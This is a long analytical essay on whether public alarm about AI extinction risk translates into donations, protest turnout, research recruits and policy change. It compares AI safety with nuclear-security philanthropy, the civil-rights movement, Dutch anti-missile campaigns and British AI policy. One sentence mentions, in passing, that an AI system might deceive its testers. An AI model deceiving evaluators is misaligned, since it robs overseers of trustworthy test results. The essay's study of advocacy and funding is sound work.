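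MacArthur wasn't short of money when it decided to wind down its nuclear security funding. Krepon's *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* notes that its assets had grown significantly. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reports the official explanation that the programme was always meant to be temporary and that a review halfway through had informed the decision. MacArthur had hoped the world would eliminate the materials used in nuclear weapons by 2025, and its board no longer thought this realistic.

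Joan Rohlfing, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, offers a different account, though she says she can't speak for MacArthur. The foundation had a new president, who was reviewing its priorities. Its chief nuclear grantmaker had just left for another job, so nobody senior remained to argue for the programme. She adds that since the end of the Cold War, knowledge of nuclear issues among MacArthur's leaders had declined along with the public's interest. The foundation put its money into climate change and social justice instead.

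If Rohlfing is right, public opinion did influence this decision, but slowly and through the people who ran the foundation. John D. MacArthur died in 1978, so a board now controls his fortune, and its members and interests change. Boards recruit from an educated public that in 2020 was talking about climate and race far more than about missiles. That may be why sudden fear after the invasion didn't bring MacArthur back, though decades of fading interest may have contributed to its exit. Tuna, Moskovitz and Tallinn, by contrast, are giving away their own money and can stick to an unfashionable cause for as long as they like.

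The earlier decline in nuclear funding fits this account. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) cites Mitchel Wallerstein, a former vice-president of MacArthur, for the 1984 and 1994 figures. He also counted 55 foundations in 1988, so twenty had left before the Cold War ended, while the Freeze movement was shrinking. But relations with the Soviet Union were also improving, so donors may have been reacting to a smaller danger rather than a calmer public. Some funders thought arms control had stalled, and others doubted that private money had done much to end the Cold War.

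### Does attention bring new donors?

So far, public attention has brought few large donors to AI safety. The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time, and that rising interest in AI hadn't yet produced much money from "newly converted" people.

Two newer funders had become more prominent by November. The Astralis Foundation pools money from "well over a dozen donors across several countries" and planned to raise or give about $100 million during the year. In September the German technology investor Jan Beckers promised €50 million over three to seven years. Together they account for about 6% of the expected total for 2026. Beckers set up his foundation in 2023, so anyone looking a year later for ChatGPT's effect on his giving would have missed most of it. Donations may likewise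 not reflect the current alarm until 2028 or 2029.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that Coefficient directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, more than double the amount in 2024. That total covers all its causes, including global health, so it doesn't show how many of these donors care about extinction.

An ordinary person who becomes worried about AI can't easily give to these funds. Manifund reports that Coefficient is looking for people who can give more than $250,000 a year. Longview's private funds accept donors giving over $100,000, and its advisory service is for those who give at least $1 million a year. Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund accept small gifts, but together they expect to give away only about $12 million in 2026, less than 1% of the total.

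A worried person can instead give directly to a campaign group such as PauseAI or ControlAI, which want to stop or restrict the development of more powerful AI. The table doesn't include these gifts, so small donations could have risen a lot without it showing the increase. In Jain's poll, about 2% of registered voters, or about 3.4 million Americans, both thought AI likely to cause extinction and named it among their top two issues. If each of them gave $100 a year, they would raise $340 million, a third of what Coefficient expects to give. Most of them presumably give nothing, but the calculation supports the 2018 commenter's view that donations depend mainly on the people who are very concerned.

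Donors can also change public opinion. The Future of Life Institute, another campaign group, pays people who make videos and other online material about AI safety, and is prioritizing content about losing control of AI. So if concern and donations rise together, the donations may have caused some of the concern.

### Political openings and bad publicity

Even a donor who doesn't care what the public thinks may care whether her grant will work. Someone who funds research on AI law will probably give more when a legislature is about to vote on an AI bill. Longview gives the example of the end of the Cold War, when many people already had a vague fear that Soviet weapons would fall into the wrong hands. Philanthropists paid for work that turned this fear into a specific proposal, which became a large American programme to secure and dismantle those weapons. If the Soviet Union hadn't just collapsed,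 the same grant would probably have produced a report that few people read. MacArthur, by contrast, left the field after concluding that its goal was out of reach.

Funders also worry about whom they are associated with. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant to a researcher after learning of public statements that it found "objectionable" and contrary to its values. The organisation that runs the fund's grant process also doesn't want to support people who advocate violence, or work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. These policies may be purely a matter of principle, but they also make the organisation less likely to fund someone who embarrasses it. Wanting to avoid scandal doesn't make donors give more to whatever worries the majority.

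### Did radicals bring in money for moderates?

The sociologist Herbert Haines argued that donors can react to a frightening movement by funding a milder one. He studied the American civil rights movement, first in an article on its funding from 1957 to 1970 and then in a book. Morgan (1990) reviews the book in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*. Haines collected figures on how much seven organisations received from outsiders, including individuals, churches, unions, foundations and the government. The most moderate was the National Urban League, and the most radical was the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC).

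The moderate groups' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total income rose sharply in the 1960s. After 1965, income fell for SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality, the second most radical of the seven groups. Both were turning towards Black Power as riots broke out in American cities. Haines concluded that white donors and officials supported the moderates because the radicals alarmed them, which he called a positive "radical flank effect". Chenoweth and Schock (2017) list other scholars who reached similar conclusions.

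The income data are poor because Haines had to estimate 46% of the outside income or leave it out. He also didn't include the income of the Black Panthers or the Black Muslims, although he thought their growing appeal helped the moderates.

Even perfect figures wouldn't show that radicals caused the increase. The moderates' income began to rise in 1957, nine years before "Black Power" became a national slogan. Haines could reply that sit-ins seemed radical to many white people in 1960. But those people had also seen police attack peaceful marchers on television, and might have donated out of sympathy rather than fear. Haines's method can't separate these explanations, because he counted a rise in moderates' outside income as a sign that radicals had helped them. The moderates' income would also rise if donors switched from SNCC to the Urban League, which would leave the movement with no more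 money than before.

Experiments avoid some of these problems. In *The Radical Flank*, people read a fake newspaper article about a protest movement that was either peaceful, violent or divided between the two. The presence of violent radicals increased support for the moderates among 485 participants who read about a campaign over sustainable food at a British university, but only reduced support for the radicals among 455 who read about American opponents of fracking. Support here meant saying they would join or donate, without having to do either.

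Radicals may therefore make moderates look better by comparison, but this doesn't reliably bring in more money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's caution suggests that in AI, donors who are frightened by some campaigners may become more nervous about all campaigning.

### New fortunes from AI companies

The next large sums will probably come from people who got rich from AI. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, a stake worth over $200 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation. Giving half a percent of that to AI safety each year would match Coefficient Giving's AI budget. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, though they aren't legally bound to. Coefficient is planning for a wave of new money without knowing its size or timing.

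The new donors' wealth depends much more on investors' hopes for AI than on the public's fears of it. If voters became frightened enough to elect a government that sharply restricted AI companies, the companies' shares would probably fall, and these donors would have less to give to AI safety.

Money from the industry also makes it harder to criticise. A researcher whose salary comes from OpenAI's largest shareholders may hesitate to say that OpenAI's newest model is too dangerous to release. Astralis refuses donations from major AI companies and their employees for similar reasons. Coefficient invests in for-profit companies working on AI and biosecurity. By default, it donates its shares in them to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it won't profit if the policies it funds help those companies.

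### Fast decisions by a few people

Private donors can act much faster than a democracy. Twelve days after the first conversation about an institute to get leading mathematicians working on AI safety, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for it. A typical grant there needs approval only from the person who investigated it and one other person. In August 2026 it committed $352 million to AI safety and related work. Congress did not fund the White House's pandemic plan, despite having almost a year to do so.

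All the private money expected for AI safety in 2026 is about 0.6% of the $300 billion a year that Jones's benchmark implies for the United States. It can pay for research, training and draft laws, but not for a national programme.

Depending on a few donors also means depending on the judgement of their few advisers. Coefficient has 43 grantmakers working on AI, each responsible for an average of about $23 million in 2026. If they share a mistaken belief about which research is useful, voters can't remove them, and few other funders are large enough to support the alternatives.

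A large donor can also leave as quickly as it arrived. By its own estimate, which Rohlfing quotes, MacArthur had provided about 45% of private funding for groups working on nuclear issues, mainly in the United States, before it left. Figures in Toma (2022), *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, imply a share of about a third, or $15 million of $47 million a year. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* reports that the foundation's grants made up a quarter of the association's budget, and asks readers for donations to help fill the gap.

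Toma predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". Total funding has fallen less than that would suggest, partly because Longview began funding nuclear work. Longview's current estimate of $45 million a year is close to the earlier $47 million, though prices have risen by roughly a quarter since 2020, so the money buys considerably less. Three years after the invasion of Ukraine, Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) announced $10.2 million from several funders to encourage others to join them.

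Donors who keep funding a movement can change its goals. *The Price of Civil Rights* traces a major shift in the agenda of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) in the early twentieth century to its biggest funder, the Garland Fund. The NAACP had put most of its effort into stopping lynching and other racial violence, but the fund was more interested in education, and the organisation moved towards challenging segregated schools. That campaign eventually won one of the most important cases in American history, but it wasn't the one the NAACP's leaders had considered most urgent.

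## Does public concern bring people into the field?

Most people who worry about existential risk can't give enough money to make much difference to the large funds, but they can give their time. Campaigns need many people for an afternoon, and public concern helps to fill their marches, though far fewer people march than sympathise. There is less evidence that concern produces researchers. Research institutes and government offices need a few people for years and have to pay them, so the number of researchers also depends on how many posts there are.

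### From sympathy to a march

In October 1983 Dutch peace groups demonstrated in The Hague against a plan to station American cruise missiles in the Netherlands. The social scientists Klandermans and Oegema used the demonstration to study why sympathisers stay at home. According to *Micromobilization*, a teaching text on how people join movements, 74% of the study's respondents opposed the missiles and 4% marched, or about one opponent in 18.

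Klandermans and Oegema describe four steps to taking part in a movement. A person has to sympathise with it, be reached by its campaign, want to take part, and overcome any obstacle, such as illness or work. They call the sympathisers the movement's *mobilisation potential*, the people it could in principle recruit. Of every 100 Dutch respondents, 26 dropped out at the first step because they didn't oppose the missiles. Another 70 agreed with the movement but dropped out at one of the other three steps.

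Sympathisers were more likely to go if they knew others who were going and thought the march would push their government to work against the arms race, even if they didn't believe it would stop the missiles. Contact with the campaign seems to have been essential. Walgrave and Klandermans (2010) report that nobody the organisers failed to reach took part. But only 4% of respondents marched, so the survey included few marchers and could easily have missed the occasional person who went without any contact.

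These figures allow a rough estimate of how greater sympathy would affect turnout. Out of 1,000 adults, 740 oppose the missiles and 40 march. If opposition rises by ten percentage points, to 840 adults, and the new opponents march at the same rate as the existing ones, about 45 people will march. If the campaign instead reaches twice as many sympathisers, and those newly reached respond at the same rate as the rest, 80 will march.

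A campaign can double the share of sympathisers it reaches only if it has reached no more than half of them. If it has already reached 80%, reaching the rest would produce 50 marchers, still slightly more than the 45 produced by raising sympathy ten points. Raising sympathy ten points becomes the better option only once the campaign has reached about 88% of its sympathisers.

Both estimates are probably too high. People who have only just changed their minds tend to be less committed, and the sympathisers a campaign hasn't reached probably have fewer friends in the movement. The gain also depends on how much support a cause already has. Ten more percentage points of sympathy would increase the Dutch movement's potential by only about an eighth, but would triple that of a cause with 5% support.

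On AI, American campaigners look more like the Dutch. In the Politico poll, 48% of adults wanted to pause AI development. If those adults marched at the Dutch rate, nearly 7 million would turn out, far more than any protest against AI has drawn. Telling a pollster you would choose a pause is evidently a much weaker commitment than opposing missiles about to arrive in your country.

AI campaigners also have fewer organisations to call on. Klandermans (2015) explains in *Collective Action* that a movement can reach its sympathisers through existing networks, such as churches, unions and political parties, or build its own. Using existing networks is easier, but the other organisation may pull out or use the campaign for its own purposes. The networks of Black churches made the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955 possible. The churches' finance committees collected money for the movement, and their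 regular meetings became mass meetings where people volunteered and heard news that local radio and television wouldn't broadcast.

Unions whose members fear losing work to AI could do something similar for AI campaigners. They would probably want to march about jobs, though, and might leave once an employer offered them a good deal.

### Why sympathisers drop out

Signing a petition is much easier than marching, but campaigns lose sympathisers there too. Oegema and Klandermans later followed 224 people during a petition against the same missiles. Of those who at first intended to sign, 18.2% had changed their minds several months later, and 14.8% of the rest still didn't sign. So about 70 of every 100 people who meant to sign did. With such a small sample, each percentage could be wrong by five points or more.

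Weak commitment contributed to some sympathisers changing their minds and others never signing, but so did the people around them. Those who changed their minds had little support from people they knew, while those who still agreed but never signed tended not to be in contact with anyone who had signed.

This suggests that public opinion could bring in recruits by surrounding existing sympathisers with people who agree with them, as well as by creating new ones. Suppose a woman who worries about AI has five close friends who are typical of the population. If 10% of the population shares her worry, there is a 59% chance that none of her friends shares it. If 30% share it, that chance falls to 17%.

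People often choose friends who already agree with them, so friends aren't a random sample. This also makes the petition results harder to interpret, because committed opponents of the missiles may simply have had more friends in the peace movement.

More attention can also reduce support for a cause. A research project described on Grantome studied a Dutch campaign in which millions of people sent the government postcards against cruise missiles. According to its description, support for a popular issue may fall as the issue becomes politicised. If AI safety became a Democratic cause in the United States, a worried Republican might find her friends becoming less sympathetic even as national concern rose.

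Residents near the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had better reason than most to act. After an accident there in 1979, more than 150,000 people temporarily left their homes. Some residents formed a group to stop the plant from restarting and to monitor the clean-up. Only 13% of people who agreed with these goals took part in the group's activities.

*Micromobilization* lists the reasons the others gave for not taking part. The most common was that they hadn't known the group existed (26%), and another 8% said nobody had invited them. Only 4% denied that the problem was serious. Even near a damaged reactor, lack of contact with the group explained far more absences than lack of concern did. Some of the answers may be excuses, since it is more comfortable to blame family commitments (18%) than to admit not caring enough. But people have less reason to pretend they had never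 heard of the group.

### Why fear of extinction may not fill a square

People who agree with a movement are more likely to join it. *Social movements and collective behavior* (da Costa, Páez and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of earlier reviews. Participation had a correlation of 0.44 with attitudes such as agreement with the movement's goals, 0.36 with the belief that the group could succeed, and 0.34 with identifying with the group. Each factor alone therefore accounts for about 12% to 19% of the variation in participation (the square of the correlation). Some of the underlying studies counted attitudes and intentions as well as behaviour, so the link with actually taking part is probably weaker.

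Extinction does poorly on the other two factors. In the 2024 survey by Coleman and colleagues, Americans rated individual citizens as the least able to reduce the risk. *The social psychology of protest* (van Stekelenburg and Klandermans, 2013) reports that people are most strongly motivated to protest when they feel that both they and their group have received less than they deserve. Farmers facing subsidy cuts can march together against a ministry, but extinction would happen to everyone, so it doesn't single out any group.

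Fear may even discourage people from protesting. Klandermans describes anger as an emotion that moves people to protest and fear as one that holds them back. In his study of migrants, those who felt able to change things were angrier and less afraid. It isn't clear how far this finding applies to AI, because migrants may fear the police or losing their jobs, whereas someone afraid of AI has little to fear from attending a march. But it does fit the resistance to data centres, where residents had a specific company to be angry with and a building they could hope to stop.

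A campaign that raised people's estimate of the risk from 5% to 20%, without giving them anything useful to do, might therefore make more people anxious but create hardly any new activists. The Dutch organisers had an easier task because their government still had to decide whether to accept the missiles.

Whether people take part also depends on how many others they expect to join. Klandermans points out that a march with few people is unlikely to influence anyone, so people who expect a low turnout stay away, which keeps turnout low. Publicising how many people are worried could break this pattern, even if it didn't make anybody more worried.

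### Long-term activists and researchers

The same publicity could discourage someone deciding whether to devote years to the problem. According to Klandermans, long-term activists know that other sympathisers benefit from their work without helping, but they do it anyway because they care a great deal and believe that nobody else will. If the newspapers report that most of the country is alarmed about AI, a software engineer might reasonably conclude that somebody else will deal with it. There is no good estimate of how often this happens.

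Movements also need fewer long-term activists than marchers. Klandermans writes that organisers usually look for long-term activists among people they already know, and often find enough there. Once a network has enough activists to maintain it, each additional one adds much less. A local group may run no better with twenty organisers than with ten, whereas a march of 200,000 people is more impressive than one of 100,000.

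Freedom Summer, a 1964 project that took volunteers to Mississippi to register Black voters, shows who can make a large commitment. The sociologist Doug McAdam found that 90% of the volunteers had already been active in a movement or civic organisation. Only 22% had full-time jobs, and most of those were teachers with the summer off. Fewer than 10% were married, and 2% had children. Many other Americans supported civil rights just as sincerely but had families to provide for.

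A research career partly removes that obstacle because it pays a salary. A mother of two who couldn't spend an unpaid summer in Mississippi could take a job testing AI models. Recruitment to research therefore depends more on money than recruitment to protest does, because an organisation with funds can hire people a volunteer movement would lose.

Personal contact seems to matter for these careers too. In Rethink Priorities' surveys of the effective altruism community, many people said they first heard of effective altruism through someone they knew or through 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. But these surveys reach people who joined that community and miss others, such as a civil servant who read about AI in a newspaper and transferred to a government team working on it.

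People's own accounts of why they joined can also be misleading. *Micromobilization* describes interviews with 34 women in one movement. Eight had joined on their own initiative, 13 through friends or acquaintances, 10 through relatives, and 3 through husbands or boyfriends. Many said they joined because their beliefs had changed, but for most of them the change came after they had met other members. Similarly, an AI researcher who says she entered the field because she was worried about extinction may have become worried after a friend in the field invited her to a reading group.

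Some people join a cause without being recruited. The sociologist Kristin Luker found that most of the American abortion-rights activists she studied had been recruited by others, while the anti-abortion activists were more likely to have sought out the movement themselves. General publicity probably matters more for people who seek out a cause themselves, because they only need to learn that it exists. Some future AI researchers may be like this, particularly those who already have the right skills and want work that matters.

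### When there are more applicants than posts

AI capabilities, funding for AI safety and public alarm about AI have all grown since 2022, so it is hard to tell which of them is responsible for any growth in the number of researchers. A graduate who entered the field this year might have joined because she was frightened, because a job had opened up, or because a frightened donor had paid for the job.

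Nuclear risk is a better comparison because public fear rose as funding fell. In 2022, Russia's threats revived fear of nuclear war just as the MacArthur Foundation was leaving the field. Toma predicted that the lost funding would cause a brain drain, but if public fear were enough to attract researchers, the field should have been about to grow. This was a forecast rather than a count of researchers, but it shows that someone studying the field expected funding to matter more than fear.

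When there are more applicants than places, greater public concern can improve the quality of recruits without increasing their number. MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, turns away most of its applicants. If a similar programme chose the best 100 of 1,000 applicants whose ability followed a bell curve, their average ability would be about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean of all applicants. If public concern doubled the number of applicants without changing the distribution of ability, the average of the best 100 would rise to about 2.06 standard deviations above the mean.

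This assumes that the programme can recognise ability, and that the extra applicants are as able as the first thousand. If publicity mostly attracts people with no relevant skills, the programme will have more applications to read but few more good candidates.

Experienced people are harder to find than applicants. Someone who has just learned about the subject can't fill one of Coefficient Giving's few grantmaking posts. Public concern might help in several years, once some newcomers have gained experience.

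Public concern can also create jobs in the field by persuading governments to pay for them. If a law requires companies to report safety incidents, the government needs officials who can understand the reports. Voters who bring about such a law will draw in people who may never have worried about extinction, including some who just want a secure government job.

### Averages and the very concerned

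The commenter from 2018 was probably right that recruitment depends more on how many people are very concerned than on average opinion. But average opinion can still matter, because a small change in the average can cause a large change in the number of very concerned people.

Suppose concern about extinction follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and only people who score above 3 would consider changing careers. The table gives the number of such people per million adults.

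| What happens to public opinion | Average | Standard deviation | People above 3, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1,350 |
| Everyone becomes slightly more concerned | 0.2 | 1 | 2,560 |
| The average rises, but views become more alike | 0.2 | 0.9 | 930 |
| The average stays the same, but views spread out | 0 | 1.1 | 3,190 |

In the second row, the typical person becomes only as concerned as someone who used to be at the 58th percentile. A pollster might barely notice this shift, yet it nearly doubles the number of potential recruits. The proportional increase is larger when the threshold is higher. If a career change required a score above 4, the same shift would multiply the number of recruits by about 2.3, though only from 32 to 72 per million people.

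In the third row, average concern rises but the number of potential recruits falls by almost a third. This could happen if public discussion persuaded people who had never thought about extinction that it deserves some attention, while reassuring those who had been most afraid. In the fourth row, an argument about AI makes some people more worried and others dismissive. The average doesn't change, but the number of potential recruits more than doubles.

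The bell curve is a guess, and it is least reliable at the extremes, where the recruits are. Concern may not follow a single curve. If nearly everyone who enters AI safety research is a computer science student who heard about it from a friend or professor, the general public's views have little effect on recruitment. The field's early history supports this, since it had donors and researchers before most of the public had heard of the danger.

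The polls on AI can't show whether extreme concern has changed along with average concern, because none of them identifies people who would change careers. It would be more useful to ask the same people every year whether they had attended a meeting, applied for a job or given money because of the risk.

Even a small minority of the public would be enough for the research field to recruit from. Jain's poll suggests that roughly 3.4 million American voters seem to be in the group most concerned about extinction. If one in a thousand of them applied for work on the problem, there would be 3,400 applicants. More concern would bring more applicants, but an organisation that needs a cryptographer or someone who can draft legislation would gain more from finding the few suitable people among those 3.4 million. A campaign planning a march would want to reach as many of the rest as it could.

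## Is it better to persuade the public or the people who decide?

In 2023 the British government set up an expert taskforce on AI and hosted an international summit on its dangers, though hardly any voters had asked for either. Evidently, a few well-placed people can get a government to act. But the taskforce cost little and the summit produced no binding commitments. Britain still has no law on the most powerful AI models, and some campaigners think it won't get one until voters demand it.

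### The case for a small audience

The Centre for Effective Altruism, whose intern ran the 2018 survey, explained its wariness of publicity in a 2017 post, *The Fidelity Model of Spreading Ideas*. The post compares publicity to the game of telephone, in which a message gets distorted as people whisper it down a line. Its main example is "earning to give", the idea that some people do more good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of their income than by working for a charity. Whether that is true of a particular person depends on details such as who would otherwise have taken the job. A philosophy paper can include those details, but reporters wrote headlines like "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

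On this model, a good channel conveys many ideas in depth, lets the audience respond and reaches people when they are open to changing their minds. A long conversation does all three, unlike a political argument on Twitter, which does none. The Centre for Effective Altruism also worried that people who dislike a crude version of an idea won't consider the full one, so publicity could win some supporters now and lose more later. Its *Models of Community Building* still favours conversation and detailed research over the mass media. *Revisiting EA's media policy* criticises the community for adopting this caution without discussing its downsides, and reports that the Centre's new head of communications agreed with many of the criticisms.

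The model suits recruitment better than politics. Someone planning a career in AI safety needs the details, but a voter can want independent tests of AI systems without knowing how a system might deceive its testers. People similarly support testing medicines without knowing the technical details.

Another reason for keeping quiet is that telling the world AI could become powerful enough to end humanity may make ambitious people want to build it first. This worry has less force now that AI companies advertise the power of their own products. It still justifies care with engineered viruses, because a vivid campaign might give somebody the idea of making one. Campaigners can ask for better vaccines without explaining how to cause a pandemic.

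### Could a movement make things worse?

Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* makes a more political case against going to the public. He argues that a mass movement can't keep up with the subject. If campaigners had built one around stopping at the level of GPT-4, or at a fixed amount of computing power, its central demand would already be unworkable. Experts can drop an outdated proposal quickly, but a movement's members may see a change in its demands as betrayal, and they have no way to check whether the change was right. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can observe whether the chance of extinction is falling.

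Leicht's example of a successful movement is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with different motives behind one demand but couldn't unite them behind another. The example is odd because, when Leicht wrote in September 2025, Nigel Farage had gathered many of the same voters behind a new party, Reform UK, which was leading the national polls.

He is more convincing when he predicts that other causes would take over the movement, because most people who dislike AI dislike it for other reasons, such as the effect of data centres on the environment. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* likewise finds little that unites striking Hollywood writers, residents fighting a data centre and researchers who worry about superintelligence.

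Leicht also fears that organised support would discredit genuine support. He thinks 99 senators voted against the ban on state AI laws partly because they believed the opposition to it came from ordinary people. A senator cares about five thousand protesters because they may show what millions of others think, not because she needs their votes, and they are weaker evidence if a donor paid to bring them together. But opponents will say that almost any campaign's support is manufactured. Reagan said something similar about the Nuclear Freeze, which still pushed him into arms talks.

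Finally, Leicht expects the public to confuse protesters with the experts who advise governments. He accepts that a radical group can help moderates, but only if people can tell the two apart. Shared donors make that harder. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* reports that Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation pays for most of Coefficient Giving's more conventional work, gave $10 million in early 2026 to an organisation that campaigns for a worldwide halt to advanced AI.

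Leicht would rather see separate groups that speak for young people, workers or artists on the issues that affect them. His model is Encode, a youth group that has made progress by campaigning against child sexual abuse images. Such a group can survive the failure of any one proposal about superintelligence, but it has less reason to care about superintelligence.

### Why some experts went public

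The organisation Moskovitz supported, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked mainly on technical research until about 2022. MIRI (2024) set out a new aim of convincing the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI. It expected ordinary political bargaining to reduce this demand to a useless compromise, so it decided to state its view bluntly and leave diplomacy to others.

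MIRI's main audience is still officials and their advisers. It also wants to reach the public, because elected officials like to please their constituents and because reaching officials one at a time takes a lot of resources. It doesn't organise protests. So MIRI and Leicht disagree more about how much to ask for than about whom to persuade.

In September 2025 two of MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. MIRI (2025) reports that millions of people watched interviews with them, and that several members of Congress said the book had affected their thinking. MIRI admits it can't yet tell how much action will follow. (Politicians are also in the habit of telling authors that they enjoyed the book.)

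Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US to do the organising that MIRI avoids. Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore* lists its work as educating the public and officials, building local groups and lobbying for a treaty to pause the most advanced AI. Part of the case for such a group is that it complements the work of researchers who advise AI companies. These researchers depend on a company's goodwill, but the company has more reason to listen to them when there are protesters outside. "Pause" is also short enough to be repeated accurately, which partly answers the objection from the fidelity model. Protesters only have to show that people want a law, and experts can supply the details.

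In practice, the two sides don't always cooperate. *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry* recounts that Elmore publicly commented "Sellout" when Joe Carlsmith, a well-known researcher on AI risk, announced that he was joining Anthropic.

### Britain in 2023 and afterwards

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a plan for AI that stressed innovation and proposed no new law. By November the government had put £100 million into a taskforce on the most powerful models, brought 28 countries to Bletchley Park for a summit on AI safety, and turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute.

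Experts contributed substantially to the change. In April, Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, published an essay warning of a race to build "God-like AI", and in June he became the taskforce's chair. In May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A few days later the Center for AI Safety published its warning about extinction, and in June Sunak announced the summit.

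Voters weren't demanding any of this. That year, only 17% of British people chose AI from YouGov's list of threats to humanity. But ChatGPT had put AI in the news, which probably made it easier for experts to be heard. Sunak also wanted Britain to lead the industry, and a summit helped with that. Like the search for asteroids, the taskforce was cheap and had no powerful opponents. It cost about £1.50 per British resident and didn't force companies to do anything.

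Labour won the election in July 2024 and kept the institute, which it later renamed the AI Security Institute. The summits continued in other countries, though without the word "safety" in their titles. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Britain declined to sign the final declaration. The institute still tests models only when companies agree to it, because Labour hasn't introduced the binding rules it promised.

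Less survived in the United States. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, apparently without upsetting many voters. An executive order is easier to undo than an institute, because a president can revoke it with a signature, while closing an institute means dismissing its staff and stopping its work. If millions of people had known and liked the rule, revoking it would have been politically riskier.

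ControlAI has since tried to win binding rules in Britain by talking to politicians. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes 140 introductory briefings held for the campaign between September 2024 and February 2026. More than 100 parliamentarians have now backed a statement that mentions extinction and asks for binding regulation, although staff and MPs had warned ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The first ten supporters were the hardest to find. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues to ControlAI, and growing numbers of constituents used its website to email their MPs.

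This is impressive for a small group, but 100 is about 6% of the roughly 1,700 members of Britain's national and devolved legislatures. Labour members who signed were also calling only for what their own manifesto had promised. Public pressure may have helped with some MPs, but 35% of the people briefed were members of the House of Lords, who don't face elections. Any who signed probably did so because they found the argument convincing.

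*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* compares the campaign with eight others in Britain and concludes that giving it more money would be highly cost-effective. But the comparison measures how fast each campaign recruited politicians, and their signatures don't reduce the risk by themselves. ControlAI has also written a bill against developing superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in Parliament. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* says that bills from individual members very rarely become law, mainly because Parliament gives them little time. To get further, ControlAI needs the support of the government, which controls most of that time and has more to lose than individual members do by annoying AI companies.

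### Does outreach change minds?

A talk about extinction can raise people's estimates of the risk, at least immediately afterwards. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on a March 2026 event at Harvard, where Soares spoke to about 180 people for 13 minutes, then answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin and questions from the audience. Of the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after, 29 raised their estimate of the risk, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to 60–80%, but the average rose only from about 51% to 57%.

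People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only "a little" about it raised their estimate, and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered it, but these numbers are too small to show much. Perhaps the newcomers learned something the experts already knew, or the experts were better at spotting weak arguments.

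The study had no control group answering the same questions twice without hearing the talk. Some people may have given higher numbers because they felt that was expected of them. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because the talk annoyed them, the results overstate its effect. Soares was also one of the study's two authors. Before the talk, 93% of this self-selected audience already agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. It would be more useful to know what a random sample of Americans thought six months after hearing him.

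Even a lasting change in people's estimates of the risk might not affect politics, since the experiments by Coleman and colleagues barely changed people's priorities. It is also often hard to separate the effects of outreach from those of the news. Otto reported that 12% of Americans named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction in April 2023 and 15% in April 2024, from samples of 300. The share gradually rose to 24%. Campaigners were active throughout, but AI was also improving and more people were using it. Otto calls the method rough and thinks majority support for rules aimed specifically at extinction is still unlikely.

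Campaigners can buy attention. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million. One video was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", which is close to what the Centre for Effective Altruism feared.

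### Jobs, children or extinction?

Campaigners could instead talk about dangers that people already worry about, as *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) recommends. It surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, and found that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships.

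They then tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, people saw four messages and picked the one most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Those about extinction did worst overall.

This method ranks messages against one another, so it doesn't show how many people the weakest one would move. Nobody signed anything, and three messages are a small sample of what a campaigner could say about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death and struggle with dangers they can't relate to their own lives, but they say they haven't tested these explanations for AI. Their focus groups also raised a doubt about the winning theme, because people cared a great deal about their jobs but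 tended to see retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected the problem with politics.

A campaign may not have to choose between extinction and more immediate harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also advises against opening with extinction when addressing the general public. But it cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in which messages about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about more immediate harms.

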